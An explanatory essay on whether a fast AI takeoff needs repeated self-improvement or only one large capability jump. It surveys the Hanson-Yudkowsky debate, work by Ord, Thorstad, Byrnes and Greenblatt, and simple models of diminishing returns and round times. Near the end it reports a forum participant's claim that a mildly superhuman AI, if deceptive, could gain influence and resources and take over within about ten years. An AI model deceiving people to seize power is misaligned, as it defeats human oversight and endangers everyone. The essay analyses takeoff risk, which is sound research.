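# Does a fast AI takeoff need repeated self-improvement, or only one jump in capability?

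## What does it mean for a fast takeoff to need only one jump?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far above it. People call a takeoff fast if it would be over before anyone could respond. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote much of the early work on the subject, used the term to mean weeks or hours. Others would call a takeoff fast even if it took a year or more.

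Many arguments for a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. If the loop is essential, any reason to expect it to slow to a stop is also a reason to worry less about a fast takeoff. On a rival view, one big gain would be enough, even if little followed it. Judging that view requires separating three quantities that are easy to confuse: the number of rounds of improvement, the size of the total gain, and how quickly it arrives.

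### Fast and discontinuous

A takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity (a sudden departure from the earlier trend). Suppose an AI system's score on some measure of ability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. After 21 months the score has risen eightfold. In just under three more months it doubles another seven times, reaching 1,024 times its starting value. That growth is very fast, but anyone could have predicted it by extending the trend in the early doublings.

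Now suppose a system's score doubles every year until a new algorithm quadruples it overnight, after which it goes back to doubling every year. This is a discontinuity, because two years of progress happened overnight and no one could have predicted it from the earlier trend. Whether it is also a takeoff depends on whether a fourfold increase is enough to carry the system from human level to far beyond it.

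Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes a smooth takeoff in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In this scenario, ordinary software improvements feed back into AI research, and AI becomes extremely powerful very quickly. The analysis does not depend on a discontinuous jump.

The word "jump" in the one-jump view is slightly misleading, because a single improvement might take months to spread through training runs and data centres, and its effects might look quite smooth on a chart. The gain is one-off because it does not set off a continuing series of further improvements.

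### Good's argument

The idea of the loop goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

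Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this passage tacitly assumes iteration, in which the first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the last. Good's premises establish only the first step. For an explosion, the second machine must be enough of an improvement that a third follows, and the gains must not shrink too fast after that. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine whether the gains will shrink too fast.

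Good's argument looks odd from the one-jump view, because his first machine already far surpasses every human being by definition. People have therefore fallen far behind before the explosion starts. The self-improvement loop determines how much further behind they will fall, but human superiority ends when the first machine is built, and Good's argument leaves open how anyone would build it.

### The 2008 debate

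In late 2008 Yudkowsky argued about this with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a long exchange of blog posts. The posts fill most of the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They used "foom" for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve one another rapidly in private, and then to dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to believe that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. Engelbart intended his tools to help make better tools, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need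 thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

That objection deserves more attention than defenders of the one-jump view tend to give it, because it applies with or without repeated self-improvement. If capability is mostly an accumulation of small things, a single change won't make a system much more capable.

Hanson expected fast economic growth, but he doubted that a small team or a single AI would get far ahead of everyone else. He extrapolated from the arrival of humans, farming and industry, three transitions that each raised growth rates enormously. According to Yudkowsky's paraphrase, he expected the next transition to bring an economy that doubles every month.

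Yudkowsky replied that improving things is different from improving whatever does the improving. Natural selection designed cats without much changing how natural selection works, and people invented science with much the same brains that the first farmers had. An AI that could redesign itself "right down to the level of machine code" would be improving the thing that does the improving, so Yudkowsky thought it a mistake to project growth rates from before such an AI onto the period after it.

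This is the part of his case that people remember. But recursion was one item on a list of five. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) and its sequel of the following day, *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky set out five things that could make progress abrupt:

- An *insight* is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve. Calculus is his example.
- A *cascade* is a run of different improvements in which each opens the way to the next. Farming led to repeatable trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing.
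- A *cycle* feeds the output of a process back in as its input, again and again.
- *Recursion* closes the loop on the improver itself, so that a mind redesigns the machinery it thinks with.
- *Magic* is his name for feats that a smarter mind would find and that we cannot foresee, as people in Victorian Britain could not foresee nanotechnology.

He illustrates a cycle with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team built under a Chicago sports field in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away at a k of 0.9994, but Fermi's first self-sustaining reaction had a k of 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. A very regular process can therefore change abruptly when one number rises slightly above a threshold. Much of the argument about self-improving AI is about whether it has a similar number, and whether that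 number is above or below 1.

Unlike cycles and recursion, an insight doesn't need repetition. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful, then one three times as powerful. He still expected that programmers with insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over those without them, with people doing all the work. Elsewhere in the debate he called recursive self-improvement the biggest factor behind a fast takeoff, but nowhere near the only one.

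Yudkowsky also gave an example of recursion without insight. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote and ran up to the 1980s, worked by rules of thumb and could rewrite those rules, including the rules for rewriting rules. It became champion at the war game Traveller without having played a human before. Then its progress stalled, and Lenat could not get it any further. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO could change itself but lacked the abstract understanding needed to judge which changes were worth making.

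Cascades complicate the idea of one jump. Yudkowsky guessed that humans were separated from chimpanzees by a series of improvements, each making the next more likely, rather than by a single improvement. From a distance, the series looks like a leap. "One jump" should therefore be able to cover several changes, provided that the series ends.

### The rival claim

The clearest early statement of the one-jump view is a comment on *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had founded. The post's author argued against any fast AI takeoff, on the grounds that each doubling of resources produces about the same increase in capability, in chess programs as in rockets.

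One commenter shared the doubts about recursion but rejected the conclusion. The commenter wrote that human minds run on slow hardware, and that if a person with an IQ of 150 were copied into a computer and run a million times faster, the result "might as well be a FOOM in terms of capability". At that speed, a single day would hold about 2,700 years of thinking, though the commenter admitted that speed-ups on such a scale were contentious. This would be a single huge gain. The commenter added that the arguments for friendly AI hold just as well if self-modifying AIs hit a ceiling after the first or second round.

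Friendly AI is the older name for AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and for the project of building it. Yudkowsky uses "friendly" to describe a system's ultimate goals and behavior, so even the most powerful mind could be friendly.

Another commenter on the same post argued that the first computer to get general intelligence would have a huge advantage before it did any fancy self-modification. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable even without intelligence needing to improve intelligence* reaches a similar view by considering individual genius. Several people seem to have arrived at the idea separately, and none of these sources looks like its origin. Yudkowsky himself later moved some way towards it.

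The view consists of three propositions:

A single improvement can greatly increase a system's effective capability, which is what it can get done in the world, counting its speed, its number of copies and its tools.

(b) Self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, weights or design, may stop after a round or two.

(c) The result would still be fast and dangerous.

Each of these claims can be true without the others, though people tend to accept or reject them together. Self-modification can stop early with little gain. Yudkowsky described an optimising compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, which works on its own code and never gets more than 25% faster. A new training method might produce a large gain in capability and also start a loop of self-improvement that runs for years rather than stopping early. A large gain followed by an early stop might still be harmless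 if it took twenty years to spread or if every rival got it on the same day.

An AI could also become dangerous without a gain in general ability. Another commenter on the 2010 post imagined an AI that finds a practical, fast way to factor large numbers. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on factoring being slow, so such an AI might quickly gain control of a good part of the network, even if it had improved at nothing else.

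Yudkowsky once said that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up", since a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. If the three propositions are right, an AI that flatlines could still be dangerous, depending on how capable it is when it stops improving.

### Modest in what?

The one-jump view's claim that a modest improvement would be enough could mean two things, one of which is much easier to defend.

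It could mean that a small change, such as a new algorithm that fits on a page, has a large effect on capability. A commenter on *The Curve of Capability* pointed out that no law of nature makes effects proportional to their causes, and that a single button could set off a doomsday machine. But the button works only because someone has already built the machine. A small change with a large effect generally sets off something that already existed, and a defender of the one-jump view should be able to say what that is in the case of AI.

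The essay on supergeniuses argues that small differences in how a brain is set up can noticeably affect intelligence, and that near Einstein's level a small difference in intelligence can greatly affect what a person achieves. Einstein's brain did not need three times as much training as an ordinary physics professor's. A sceptic would put only limited weight on this example. Science gives most of the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, so a list of great discoveries probably exaggerates the gap between the best physicist and the next best.

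The other reading of "modest" is that the effect is small too. The danger would then have to come from something else, perhaps a contest so close that a slight advantage decides it. This is far harder to argue, because people and institutions absorb small improvements in technology all the time. The examples above don't support it, since the factoring program involves one narrow discovery with an enormous effect on what the program can do, and the millionfold speed-up isn't modest in either sense.

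### Two meanings of self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" has a similar problem. LessWrong's reference entry defines it narrowly, as a system improving its own ability to improve itself. The entry associates the term mostly with seed AI, which is AI designed to gain intelligence mainly in this way. Human progress doesn't qualify by that standard, because people have passed on knowledge and built better tools for fifty thousand years with the same brains.

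Ord uses the term very broadly. He includes cases in which people still do almost all of the research, cases in which an AI builds an entirely new system without changing itself, and cases in which the gains only speed up progress by some multiple or quickly fizzle out.

Two people can therefore agree about every event in a scenario and still disagree about whether it involved recursive self-improvement. Suppose engineers use an AI to help design a vastly more capable successor, but the attempt to repeat this fails. Under the narrow definition, this may well be a takeoff without recursive self-improvement, since no system improved its own ability to improve itself. Under Ord's definition, it is one round of recursive self-improvement. Someone who uses Ord's definition can still hold the one-jump view, but must state it as a claim about how long the process needs to last.

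## How much can self-improvement add if it stops after a round or two?

A system can keep improving itself forever and still gain very little. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives an example in which each improvement is half the size of the last. If the system starts at 1 and first gains a half, its capability climbs to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never reaches 2. Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway self-improvement would follow.

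The first two rounds produce 75% of the total gain from this process, so stopping after them would lose only 25%.

Two rounds deliver 75% of the gain because each round adds half as much as the one before, whatever the size of the first. If the first round added 100 instead of a half, the ceiling would be 201, and two rounds would still deliver three-quarters of the gain. If the first round adds g and each later round adds a fraction q of the one before, the total gain is g / (1 − q), and the first n rounds deliver 1 − qⁿ of it. So q determines how many rounds it takes to get most of the gain, while the total also depends on g. Neither formula includes time. Walsh's system ends up only twice as capable because its first step is small, and stopping early would not by itself have kept the gain that small.

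Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains can add up without limit. His example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Each term is smaller than the last, but the sum eventually passes any number.

The mathematics is right, but it helps the case for an explosion less than it seems to, because growth without a ceiling can still be very slow. If the first gain in Walsh's system is again a half, and later gains are a half, a third, a quarter of that first gain, and so on, the system passes Walsh's ceiling of 2 in the fourth round but needs about 37 million rounds to reach 10. That would take three million years at one month per round, or fourteen months at one second per round.

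Yampolskiy also suggested that a system's discoveries might become more valuable as the system improved, in which case returns would not diminish. He called this "just as possible" as diminishing returns but gave no evidence for this claim. In earlier work, he had expected the easy improvements to come first and the later ones to be rarer and smaller.

### A tenfold first round

The one-jump view is right only if the first gain is large and later gains shrink quickly. For example, the first round could multiply capability by 10 (one order of magnitude), with each later round adding a fifth as many orders of magnitude as the one before.

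| Round | Multiplies capability by | Capability afterwards | Share of the total gain, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.58 | 15.8 | 96% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 17.4 | 99.2% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 17.7 | 99.8% |
| Limit | | 17.8 | 100% |

The total gain is 1.25 orders of magnitude, or about 18 times the starting capability. The numbers in the table are the same however long a round takes, but the speed of the takeoff depends on that length. If a round takes a month, nearly all of the gain arrives in two months, which almost anyone would call a sharp takeoff. If a round takes two years and the gain builds up steadily, the same rise takes four years, and people have time to see it coming.

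The result depends heavily on how fast the gains shrink. If the first round makes a system ten times more capable and each later round adds half as many orders of magnitude as the one before, the total gain is two orders of magnitude (a hundredfold), and the first two rounds deliver 75% of it. If each later round adds nine-tenths as many, the total is ten orders of magnitude (ten billionfold), and the first two rounds deliver only 19%. Anyone who holds the one-jump view therefore needs to explain why a process that has just made a system ten times more capable would improve it by only another 58% in the next round.

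It is also unclear what the system has 18 times as much of. Walsh points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line if you measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where players' Elo ratings are essentially logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and so roughly exponentially on the more basic measure, and neither description is obviously the right one. The choice of scale also affects the table, where two rounds deliver 96% of the gain in orders of magnitude, but 88% of it if you subtract the starting level from the final one.

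Whether there is a ceiling depends less on the scale, because a quantity with an upper limit also has one when you take its logarithm. But one measure of a system can grow without limit while another does not. Ord considers the average time a system runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%, even though the system has only learned to get everything right on one kind of task. Similarly, an AI might gain unlimited computational efficiency and still be mediocre at work where nobody has a clean way to score the answers, since much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable solutions. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more broadly that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

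### How long a round takes

Ord thinks that people who model intelligence explosions have neglected what he calls generation time, the time needed to go once around the self-improvement loop. In a common model, the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power. If the power is above 1, capability reaches infinity by a definite date. Almost everyone expects the model to fit for a while and then break down before that date.

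That model treats improvement as continuous. Real self-improvement happens in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new AI before it can help with the next one. If every step takes at least some fixed amount of time, only finitely many steps can happen by any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability then can't reach infinity by that date, though it can still grow faster than any exponential.

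Infinite growth in finite time therefore requires gains that add up without limit and generation times that add up to a finite total, which means the times must shrink towards zero quickly enough. The two series from the exchange between Walsh and Yampolskiy swap roles here. Gains can shrink like the harmonic series because its sum is unlimited, but generation times that shrink this way (a month, half a month, a third of a month and so on) would also add up without limit. Generation times that halve shrink fast enough, since a month, half a month, a quarter of a month and so on add up to two months.

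Doing very well on one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a loop in which each round multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level, while the nth round takes 1/n units of time. Despite this rapid growth, capability never reaches infinity in finite time, because the round times add up to infinity. A second loop adds only 1/n to capability in its nth round, but it does reach infinity in finite time because its rounds shorten slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 units of time.

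Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, built a simple model of this kind in 1985. In it, AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then run on the faster computers themselves. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord objects that the time per generation probably can't get close to zero. Some improvement loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. Developing better methods for the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) in seconds, but the scaffold is a tiny part of what makes a good AI researcher, so he expects improvements from rewriting it to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

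A takeoff can be fast even if capability never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord gives an example of such growth in which capability rises by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year, capability would be about 310 times its starting level. He adds that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

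The time each round of self-improvement takes is a bigger problem for the one-jump view than its defenders might expect. In the usual account of an intelligence explosion, the later rounds are fast because AI has taken over the slow parts of the work. A process that stops after two rounds ends before that happens, while human researchers and ordinary training runs still set much of the pace. A fast takeoff from one jump would therefore need another source of speed. One possibility is that the work takes a long time but its result arrives all at once, as when a model trains for months and is then ready to use in a day.

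### Where the climb could end

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. Even with perfect algorithms and hardware, a civilisation confined to one solar system can use only one star's resources. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of what another kind of algorithm could do with the same computing power. The available training data may leave out much of what a system would need to know, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Ord also includes possible "earlier limits", where progress stalls before any of these ceilings because of something about the AI that started the explosion.

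An early stop would most plausibly come from one of these earlier limits. EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules, seems to have stalled for this reason. Such a limit belongs to a particular starting system, so the next system people build may not share it, whereas a ceiling set by physics would apply to all of them.

Ord describes a typical explosion in four phases. First, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. Then AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before. Eventually capability levels off as it approaches its ceiling. The one-jump view is roughly the same, except that the middle of this sequence lasts only a couple of rounds. Ord's model allows this because he doesn't say how many rounds the middle should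 contain.

World population has followed a similar course. According to Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, it rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. A 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad, a philosopher, uses this to warn against assuming that accelerating growth will continue indefinitely. But population still multiplied several times before it slowed, and anyone who had dismissed the growth because it couldn't last would have badly underestimated the increase in the twentieth century.

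### Why it might end early

The most familiar reason self-improvement might stop early is that the easy improvements run out. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry spent vastly more on research as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same trouble, because the problems themselves get harder no matter who works on them.

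Chip research became eighteen times less productive, yet transistor counts kept doubling for four decades. This is good evidence that returns diminish, but much weaker evidence that they do so within two rounds. A self-improving AI might also increase its own research effort as it improved, so the outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder, which is an empirical question.

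Diminishing returns also don't have to lead to a ceiling. Ord notes that in the standard economic models, progress gets harder at every level but never so hard that it stops. To get a plateau, you have to add something that eventually cancels the growth, such as the strain of managing an increasingly complicated system. He also warns that returns over a limited stretch can't show whether a process will explode, because faster growth elsewhere can make up for slow growth in that stretch. This applies equally to optimists looking at a burst of progress and sceptics looking at a slow patch.

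Self-improvement may also stop early because the AI can improve only some parts of its design. Thorstad points out that if those parts take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time, the whole algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast, however much they improve. He means this as an argument against an explosion, but the same arithmetic shows that the first two rounds can bring most of the possible speedup. Making the improvable parts ten times faster brings the whole algorithm to 5.3 times its original speed. A second tenfold improvement to those parts brings it to 9.2 times, and a third adds only about 8% more.

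So the first two rounds deliver 96% of the possible gain in orders of magnitude, which matches the share in the table above only by coincidence. Later gains shrink even though the AI improves the parts it can reach by the same factor every time, because the parts it can't reach come to dominate the running time. This is the best explanation for why a large first gain would be followed by a small second one. It also limits the size of the first gain, since a system that can speed up only half of its running time will never double its speed.

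Benthall (2015) concludes in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that self-modification alone will soon run out, and that an AI would mainly need better data and faster hardware. He takes prediction as a central component of intelligence and models it with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. Such a predictor can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limits of its hardware. It can start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them, because anything it learned would count as data. It can also gather better data, but it has to do that by interacting with the world rather than by rewriting itself.

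Benthall's argument makes it plausible that pure self-modification has a limit, but it doesn't show how high that limit is. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a system that starts far below that could make a large one-off gain before reaching the limit. Its speed could also jump if its original code is inefficient. Benthall calls his case "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, and he doesn't rule out gains from data and hardware.

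Benthall also makes a more general argument from a formula in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases eventually cancel and growth approaches a constant rate. Benthall infers that there would then be no explosion and much less risk of catastrophe. He is right about the explosion, but the risk depends on how fast the linear growth is. Linear growth could mean adding the equivalent of one human researcher every century, which would be little cause for concern, or ten thousand every day.

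Another of Walsh's objections, which he considers one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had transformed speech recognition by 2016, but it hadn't improved deep learning itself, which still depended on human ingenuity. People, too, find it far easier to learn a new skill than to get better at learning in general. The claim about deep learning is now out of date. Ord gives examples of AI contributing to its own development, including a system that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation in neural networks, and AI that helps write the code for new AI. Walsh's distinction still makes sense, but it now concerns only how much AI can contribute to AI research.

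A third reason to expect small gains is that intelligence may grow less than proportionally to the resources spent on raising it, including intelligence itself. One proponent calls this the "hard intelligence hypothesis". Each generation of AI would then take longer to build than the last and improve on it by less. In the proponent's illustration, it might take a month to get from the third system to the fourth, but six months to get from the seventh to the eighth. The gain might fall from 50 points to 20, on a scale where the first self-improving system scores 100. Vastly superhuman AI would arrive eventually, but slowly. The proponent admits that the hypothesis is a strong intuition that nobody has demonstrated.

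As related evidence, Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of underground oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips has grown by a factor of about 33 million in fifty years, but few people would say that computers have become that much more intelligent.

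Ord's point about Elo weakens the evidence from chess and Go, where a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. It applies less to weather forecasts and oil reservoirs, where performance isn't measured as a logarithm of odds. Overall, the evidence makes it unlikely that a bit more hardware would produce a huge jump. The survey compares performance with computing power, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a change of method.

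These objections count much less against a single jump than against a long series of them. Thorstad argues against sustained acceleration through many orders of magnitude, and he quotes two advocates who set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The eighteenfold gain in the table falls well short of that. He grants that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, because the effect of the decline builds up over many cycles. He also accepts that one or more sharp leaps could in theory lead quickly to superintelligence, but he wants a reason to expect them. That seems fair, since an early ceiling is compatible with a large first gain but doesn't make one likely.

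The hard intelligence hypothesis is a bigger problem for the one-jump view. Its proponent suspects that every route to greater intelligence has steeply diminishing returns. If so, the first round of self-improvement should be disappointing too, unless the starting system is unusually far from the point where returns start to fall steeply. One reader of the proposal thought that people are that far from it. We get tired, bored and distracted, and large groups of us coordinate badly, so a mind with human abilities and none of these handicaps might achieve far more without being much cleverer.

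### An explosion of five rounds

A few months after ChatGPT's release, two people debated on an online forum whether an early stop would undermine Yudkowsky's case. One, an engineer, compared self-improving AI to an electronic amplifier that feeds on its own output. The amplifier's output voltage rises quickly but can't exceed the supply voltage. Similarly, the engineer argued, an AI would improve until it ran out of computing power, money and robots, or of problems hard enough to train on. The engineer expected improvement to stop at a "low superintelligence", smarter than people but not so much smarter that we would be like insects to it.

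The second, who had a doctorate in computer science, agreed that the process would hit a bottleneck, but denied that Yudkowsky's argument depended on it going on forever. An AI that can write a better successor is probably already better than the best humans at a wide range of tasks. Even if self-improvement stopped after five rounds, it would still compress several years of human research into a much shorter time.

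However, the total gain from five rounds depends on how much each one adds. If each makes the system 10% more capable, the total gain is 61%. If each doubles its capability, the system ends up 32 times as capable, and if each multiplies it by ten, 100,000 times. The important assumption is therefore about the size and speed of the rounds, namely that five of them contain several years of research.

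Most of the debate was about the level at which self-improvement would stop. The engineer argued that training stops improving an AI once it has mastered every task people have set it, and that there is a limit to how hard a task people can devise. The computer scientist replied that human researchers get round this by inventing harder tasks, so an AI that could do their job could do the same. The computer scientist also pointed to Go, where by Yudkowsky's recollection a self-taught program spent about half an hour at human level before surpassing it. Go programs also have diminishing returns, so diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that an AI will stay near human level for long. But Go has clear winners and losers, and a program can play against itself any number of times. Few other fields offer both, so the example is weak evidence about AI in general.

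By the end, they disagreed less than the tone of the debate suggests. The engineer accepted that an AI could reduce the bottlenecks over time. The computer scientist declined to defend Yudkowsky's suggestion that the end might come within days, and instead argued that a mildly superhuman system could, if it were deceptive, gain enough influence and resources to take over within about ten years.

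## What could cause a large jump without repeated self-improvement?

Thorstad wants a reason to expect a sharp leap, but that reason need not involve AI improving itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that people might build dangerous superintelligent AI without help from AI systems. They might fix the one weakness that holds back an otherwise capable system, or discover a much better learning algorithm. A capable system might also become much more capable without changing its design, by running as many copies at once or acquiring better tools and more resources.

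### One weak part

A system that is good at nearly everything can still fail at most long tasks because of a single weakness. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and the chance of a mistake is the same at every step. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole task in 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its attempts. At 99% reliability per step, it succeeds in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Going from good to very good at single steps therefore takes the system from nearly useless to useful for anyone who needs whole tasks done.

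Fixing other weaknesses could also cause a large jump. A system might reason well but forget everything it learned last week. A better memory would let it apply its reasoning to projects that take months. One participant in a debate about takeoff compared such a system to a steam locomotive with a missing part. People can push it at perhaps 1 km/h, and once someone fits the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. It never settles at 20 km/h, because nobody can push it that fast and a working engine soon goes faster.

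However, reliability usually rises gradually. If the error rate halves every year, a system that starts at 90% reliability per step completes the 50-step task 0.5% of the time at first, 8% after one year, 28% after two and 53% after three. That is a large change, but people have three years to notice it. Jobs also vary in length, so they become possible at different times. At 90% per step, the system could already complete five-step tasks 59% of the time, and at 99% it still completes only 0.7% of 500-step tasks. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the system complete tasks about ten times as long with the same success rate.

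The calculation also assumes that the system never notices its mistakes. People often fail at a step, try again and get it right. A system that gets 90% of steps right and fixes 90% of its mistakes ends up with 99% of steps right, so what current systems lack could be the ability to check their own work. A new training method might produce that ability suddenly, though early versions would probably be patchy.

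An easily fixed weakness is unlikely to last, because AI companies have every reason to look for whatever is holding their systems back. Scott Alexander, a writer who has summarised the takeoff debate, imagined a company with brilliant products but no sales department, whose sales go from near zero to millions overnight when it opens one. This can happen only if the chief executive has ignored an obvious way to make money for years. A difficult weakness could last, but difficult problems are often solved gradually. The early steam engines of Savery and Newcomen were inefficient pumps, and engines needed many more improvements before one could move its own weight.

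Gradual gains in reliability can abruptly change how useful an AI system is. While someone has to check every piece of its work, the cost of using it can't fall below the cost of checking. Once the work is good enough to go unchecked, that cost disappears almost at once. But this would happen at different times in different jobs, since a company will stop checking restaurant menus long before aircraft designs. Gains in reliability therefore seem more likely to cause jumps in particular kinds of work than one jump across all of them.

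### A different learning algorithm

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, defended the idea of a fast takeoff that doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet, closer to the one in the human brain than those used in large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. He doesn't expect large language models ever to become superintelligent.

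Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the human genome, which is fairly small. Yet with this one design, unmodified, humans invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and research.

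He expects a jump because he thinks little work will remain once the new algorithm does anything impressive. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. At the upper end, thirty people could finish in a year if the work divided evenly. He says the forecast *AI 2027* puts the corresponding figure in the millions.

Byrnes gets his low figure by contrasting the new algorithm with language models. Language models learn by imitating human writing, which quickly gives them powerful abilities but no clear way to go far beyond what people already know. A brain-like algorithm would have to work things out for itself from the start, so anything that could stop it from overtaking people would probably have stopped it before it did any valuable intellectual work. Once it could match people, more training and a little more research would take it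 further.

He also expects the algorithm to need very little hardware, perhaps a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022. He estimates that it would take at most two years to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence. He doesn't rule out that a single training run could take it from too weak to attract notice to above the human range.

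Byrnes's view is close to a pure one-jump view. In most accounts of a fast takeoff, AI multiplies the effort in Bostrom's formula. Byrnes instead expects recalcitrance (the difficulty of improvement) to be low once people have the right algorithm, so ordinary human effort is enough. He agrees that the resulting AIs could do excellent AI research, but by then the important change would already have happened, and their research would only shorten an already short period.

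Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he expects weaker versions of any new algorithm to appear before the complete one. Developers could combine these with language models, so the new algorithm would partly blend into existing trends. Inefficient versions, run on very large clusters, would also come before efficient ones. He expects someone to use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research, and thinks this would happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

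Greenblatt also doubts that AI with a simple core would take little work to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but developing it still took many years of research. Byrnes compares rapid progress past human level to a program that learns board games by playing itself. Greenblatt estimates that even in Go, getting from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

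Greenblatt's "maybe 3%" is for a very specific scenario, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s (a widely used AI chip) takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This must happen before any larger group has built powerful AI, and while other developers aren't deliberately holding back. He thought a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress was plausible but unlikely, with about a 10% chance before AI can fully automate AI research and about a 20% chance at any point before extreme superintelligence. These two estimates matter more to the one-jump view than the 3%, because the view requires a large sudden gain but not a small team or a two-week deadline.

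Whether a jump of that size would be a takeoff depends on how much it improves performance. Greenblatt equates two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). He estimates that each tenfold increase currently improves performance by about one standard deviation on the human scale. A 400-fold increase would then add 2.6 standard deviations, enough to move a system from the average of a group of people to about the group's top 0.5%. But he can imagine each tenfold increase adding four to six standard deviations around human level, in which case the same jump would add 10 to 16 and take the system far beyond any person.

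Byrnes and his readers also disagreed about whether a brain-like algorithm could be useful before it was complete. One reader argued that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they evolved. Another replied that people copying the brain might find the parts in a different order. Engineers developed the modern steam engine step by step from cruder machines, but a piece-by-piece copy of a finished engine may not run until the last piece is in. Byrnes thinks the cortex is the crucial piece, and that developers of language models already know about the others.

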